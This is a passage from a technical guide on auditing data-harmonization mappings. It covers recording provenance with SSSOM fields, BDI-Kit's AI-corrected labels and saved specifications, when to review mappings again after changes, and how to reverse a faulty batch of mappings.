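The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) has fields for most of this and stores mappings in a plain table that people can edit in a spreadsheet. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* explains that mappings from different projects are hard to combine when nobody has described how they were made. The standard was designed for links between vocabulary terms, but its specification also allows plain text values such as "II".

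| What to record | SSSOM field |
|---|---|
| Source value | subject_label, with subject_type set to "rdfs literal" |
| Target term | object_id and object_label |
| How closely the two match | predicate_id |
| Reason for the mapping | mapping_justification for the method, comment for details |
| Model or algorithm | mapping_tool and mapping_tool_version |
| Vocabulary and its edition | object_source and object_source_version |
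| Reviewer | reviewer_id, review_date and reviewer_agreement |
| First proposal, record it replaces, status | No standard field |

The predicate_id field lets a team record that a mapping loses detail. For example, the team can label the mapping from "Uncontrolled type 1 diabetes mellitus" to "Type 1 diabetes mellitus" a broad match, meaning that the target is the more general term. An analyst who needs the lost detail can then exclude the mapping.

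SSSOM requires the two terms, the relationship between them and a justification, with an exception for text values that have no identifier. The fields for the model, the vocabulary edition and the reviewer are optional. A file can therefore meet the standard and still lack information that an audit needs, so a team should make these fields compulsory in its own process.

For information that has no standard field, teams can define extra ones, preferably with names that start with "ext_". A value mapping also needs an extra field for the source column, because "II" could mean something else in another column. Each extra field holds only one simple value, so a full history of changes doesn't fit in one. A better approach is to add a new record for every change and never edit the old ones. The stage error from the BDI-Kit tutorial could then look like this:

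| Record | Source value | Target | Made by | Reason | Reviewer | Status | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | II | Stage III | Matching algorithm | Similar text (0.686) | None | Proposed | None |
| 102 | II | Stage II | Language model | GDC permits "Stage II" | None | Proposed | 101 |
| 103 | II | Stage II | Language model | Agrees with source records | Named person | Accepted | 102 |

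Software that stores only the latest review can erase this history. In sssom-pydantic, the *review* function adds a review to an SSSOM record. Adding a second review either causes an error or overwrites the first reviewer's entry, depending on the settings. A team that uses this function should save the earlier record separately.

Empty fields can also mislead. SSSOM's *reviewer_agreement* field runs from −1, when the reviewer is sure that a mapping is wrong, to 1, when the reviewer is sure it is right. According to the documentation, software should treat an empty field as 1. SSSOM's guide to confidence also suggests a formula in which an agreement of 1 overrides the original confidence. In one of the guide's examples, a text-matching algorithm wrongly matched Rocky Mountain spotted fever to its vaccine with a confidence of 0.65. If software applied the default and the formula to this match,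 its score would rise to 1.0 without any review. The default may be intended only for mappings with a named reviewer, so software should check for one before applying the default.

Blanks need similar care. SSSOM has a special value, sssom:NoTermFound, for a source term with no equivalent in the target vocabulary. The vague "NovaSeq 6000 S4 Reagent" entry had several possible matches, so it should not get this value and belongs in the log of unresolved items.

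### BDI-Kit's labels and saved specification

BDI-Kit's 2026 chat interface shows users some of this information as they work. Lopez and colleagues demonstrate it by matching a pancreatic cancer dataset to GDC. The agent lists the matches in a table, marks each one "OK" or "AI-corrected", and gives a short reason for each correction. If the user asks about a corrected match, the interface shows the original match, the agent's check of the field's permitted values, its ranking of the alternatives and its final choice.

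The decision path is useful because it lists tool calls that a reviewer can repeat. The labels are less informative. "OK" means the agent kept the match, and the interface would presumably have given this label to the tumour depth match in the Harmonia demonstration. Lopez and colleagues report no error rates for either label. A team could estimate these rates by stratifying an audit by label, as the example does with its unchanged and AI-corrected groups.

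BDI-Kit also saves the final mappings in a file called a harmonization specification, which users can apply to other datasets with the same or similar columns. In a separate demonstration, Lopez and colleagues split an endometrial cancer dataset in two, built the specification on one part and applied it to the other without repeating the matching. This shows that the file works, but the test is easy because both parts come from the same study and record values in the same way.

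The published extract from the specification contains the source column, the target column and a list of value pairs, but no reasons, labels, versions or reviewers. That is enough to repeat a conversion but not to audit it, so a team should save the decision paths and review history alongside the file. It should also record the version of the bdi-kit library because, according to the project page, the software is in alpha and its functions will change.

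### When to review mappings again

An audit result applies only to the process and data that it sampled. Three kinds of event should lead to a new review:

| Event | What could go wrong | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or prompt | New kinds of error, even if accuracy improves overall | A random sample of its first batch, and accepted mappings where it gives a different answer |
| A new vocabulary release | Retired codes, changed definitions or more suitable new codes | Mappings to any code that changed, and items marked as having no equivalent |
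| A new data source | Familiar values with different meanings, and values that nobody has mapped | All new values, and a sample of reused mappings checked against the new source's documentation |

When a new model disagrees with an accepted mapping, the team should review the mapping rather than replace it automatically. The team should also check a sample of the mappings the new model agrees with, because models often make the same errors.

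Software can compare two vocabulary releases and list the affected mappings. Some changes are harmless. In a hypothetical example from the SSSOM documentation, an anatomy vocabulary renames "insect thorax" to "thorax sensu Insecta" without changing what the term means. A changed definition is more serious, even if the code and name stay the same. At ONS, a new job classification led to faulty occupation codes, and an audit of the first few months' codes might have exposed the problem much sooner.

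### Reversing a bad batch

When an audit finds a serious error, the team has to find everything else that the same fault affected. Good records make this a search, for example for every mapping that a particular model version made with a particular prompt. The team can then reverse the damage in five steps:

1. Stop applying the suspect mappings to new data.
2. Find every record with the same cause, and any mappings that software derived from them.
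3. Add corrected records that replace the bad ones, without deleting the old versions.
4. Rebuild the converted tables from the original source values.
5. Compare the new tables with the old ones, and tell people who used the data what changed.

Derived mappings are easy to overlook. If one mapping matches term A to B and another matches B to C, software can infer a third from A to C, which will be wrong if either of the first two is. SSSOM's *derived_from* field lists the mappings behind an inference. Hoyt, who proposed the field, gives an example in *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM* in which two original mappings lead to three derived ones in several steps. A search for the mappings affected by an error therefore has to follow these links until it finds no more.

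The team has to rebuild from source values because the converted table may not contain enough information to undo the error. If both "II" and "III" became "Stage III", changing every "Stage III" back to "Stage II" would give the wrong stage to patients who had stage III cancer.

Restoring the previous version of every mapping in the batch can also add more errors than it removes. In the invented audit, undoing all 500 of the agent's corrections would remove about 23 corruptions but bring back about 400 errors. It could also erase corrections that people made later. Unless most of the batch is wrong, the team should look for what the bad changes have in common and reverse only those.

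The team can keep a rejected mapping on file so nobody adds it again. An SSSOM record can state that two terms do not match, as in the documentation's example of spotted fever and the vaccine. The corrected set should also get a new version number, which SSSOM stores in the mapping_set_version field. If researchers report the version they used, the team can work out which published results need rerunning.
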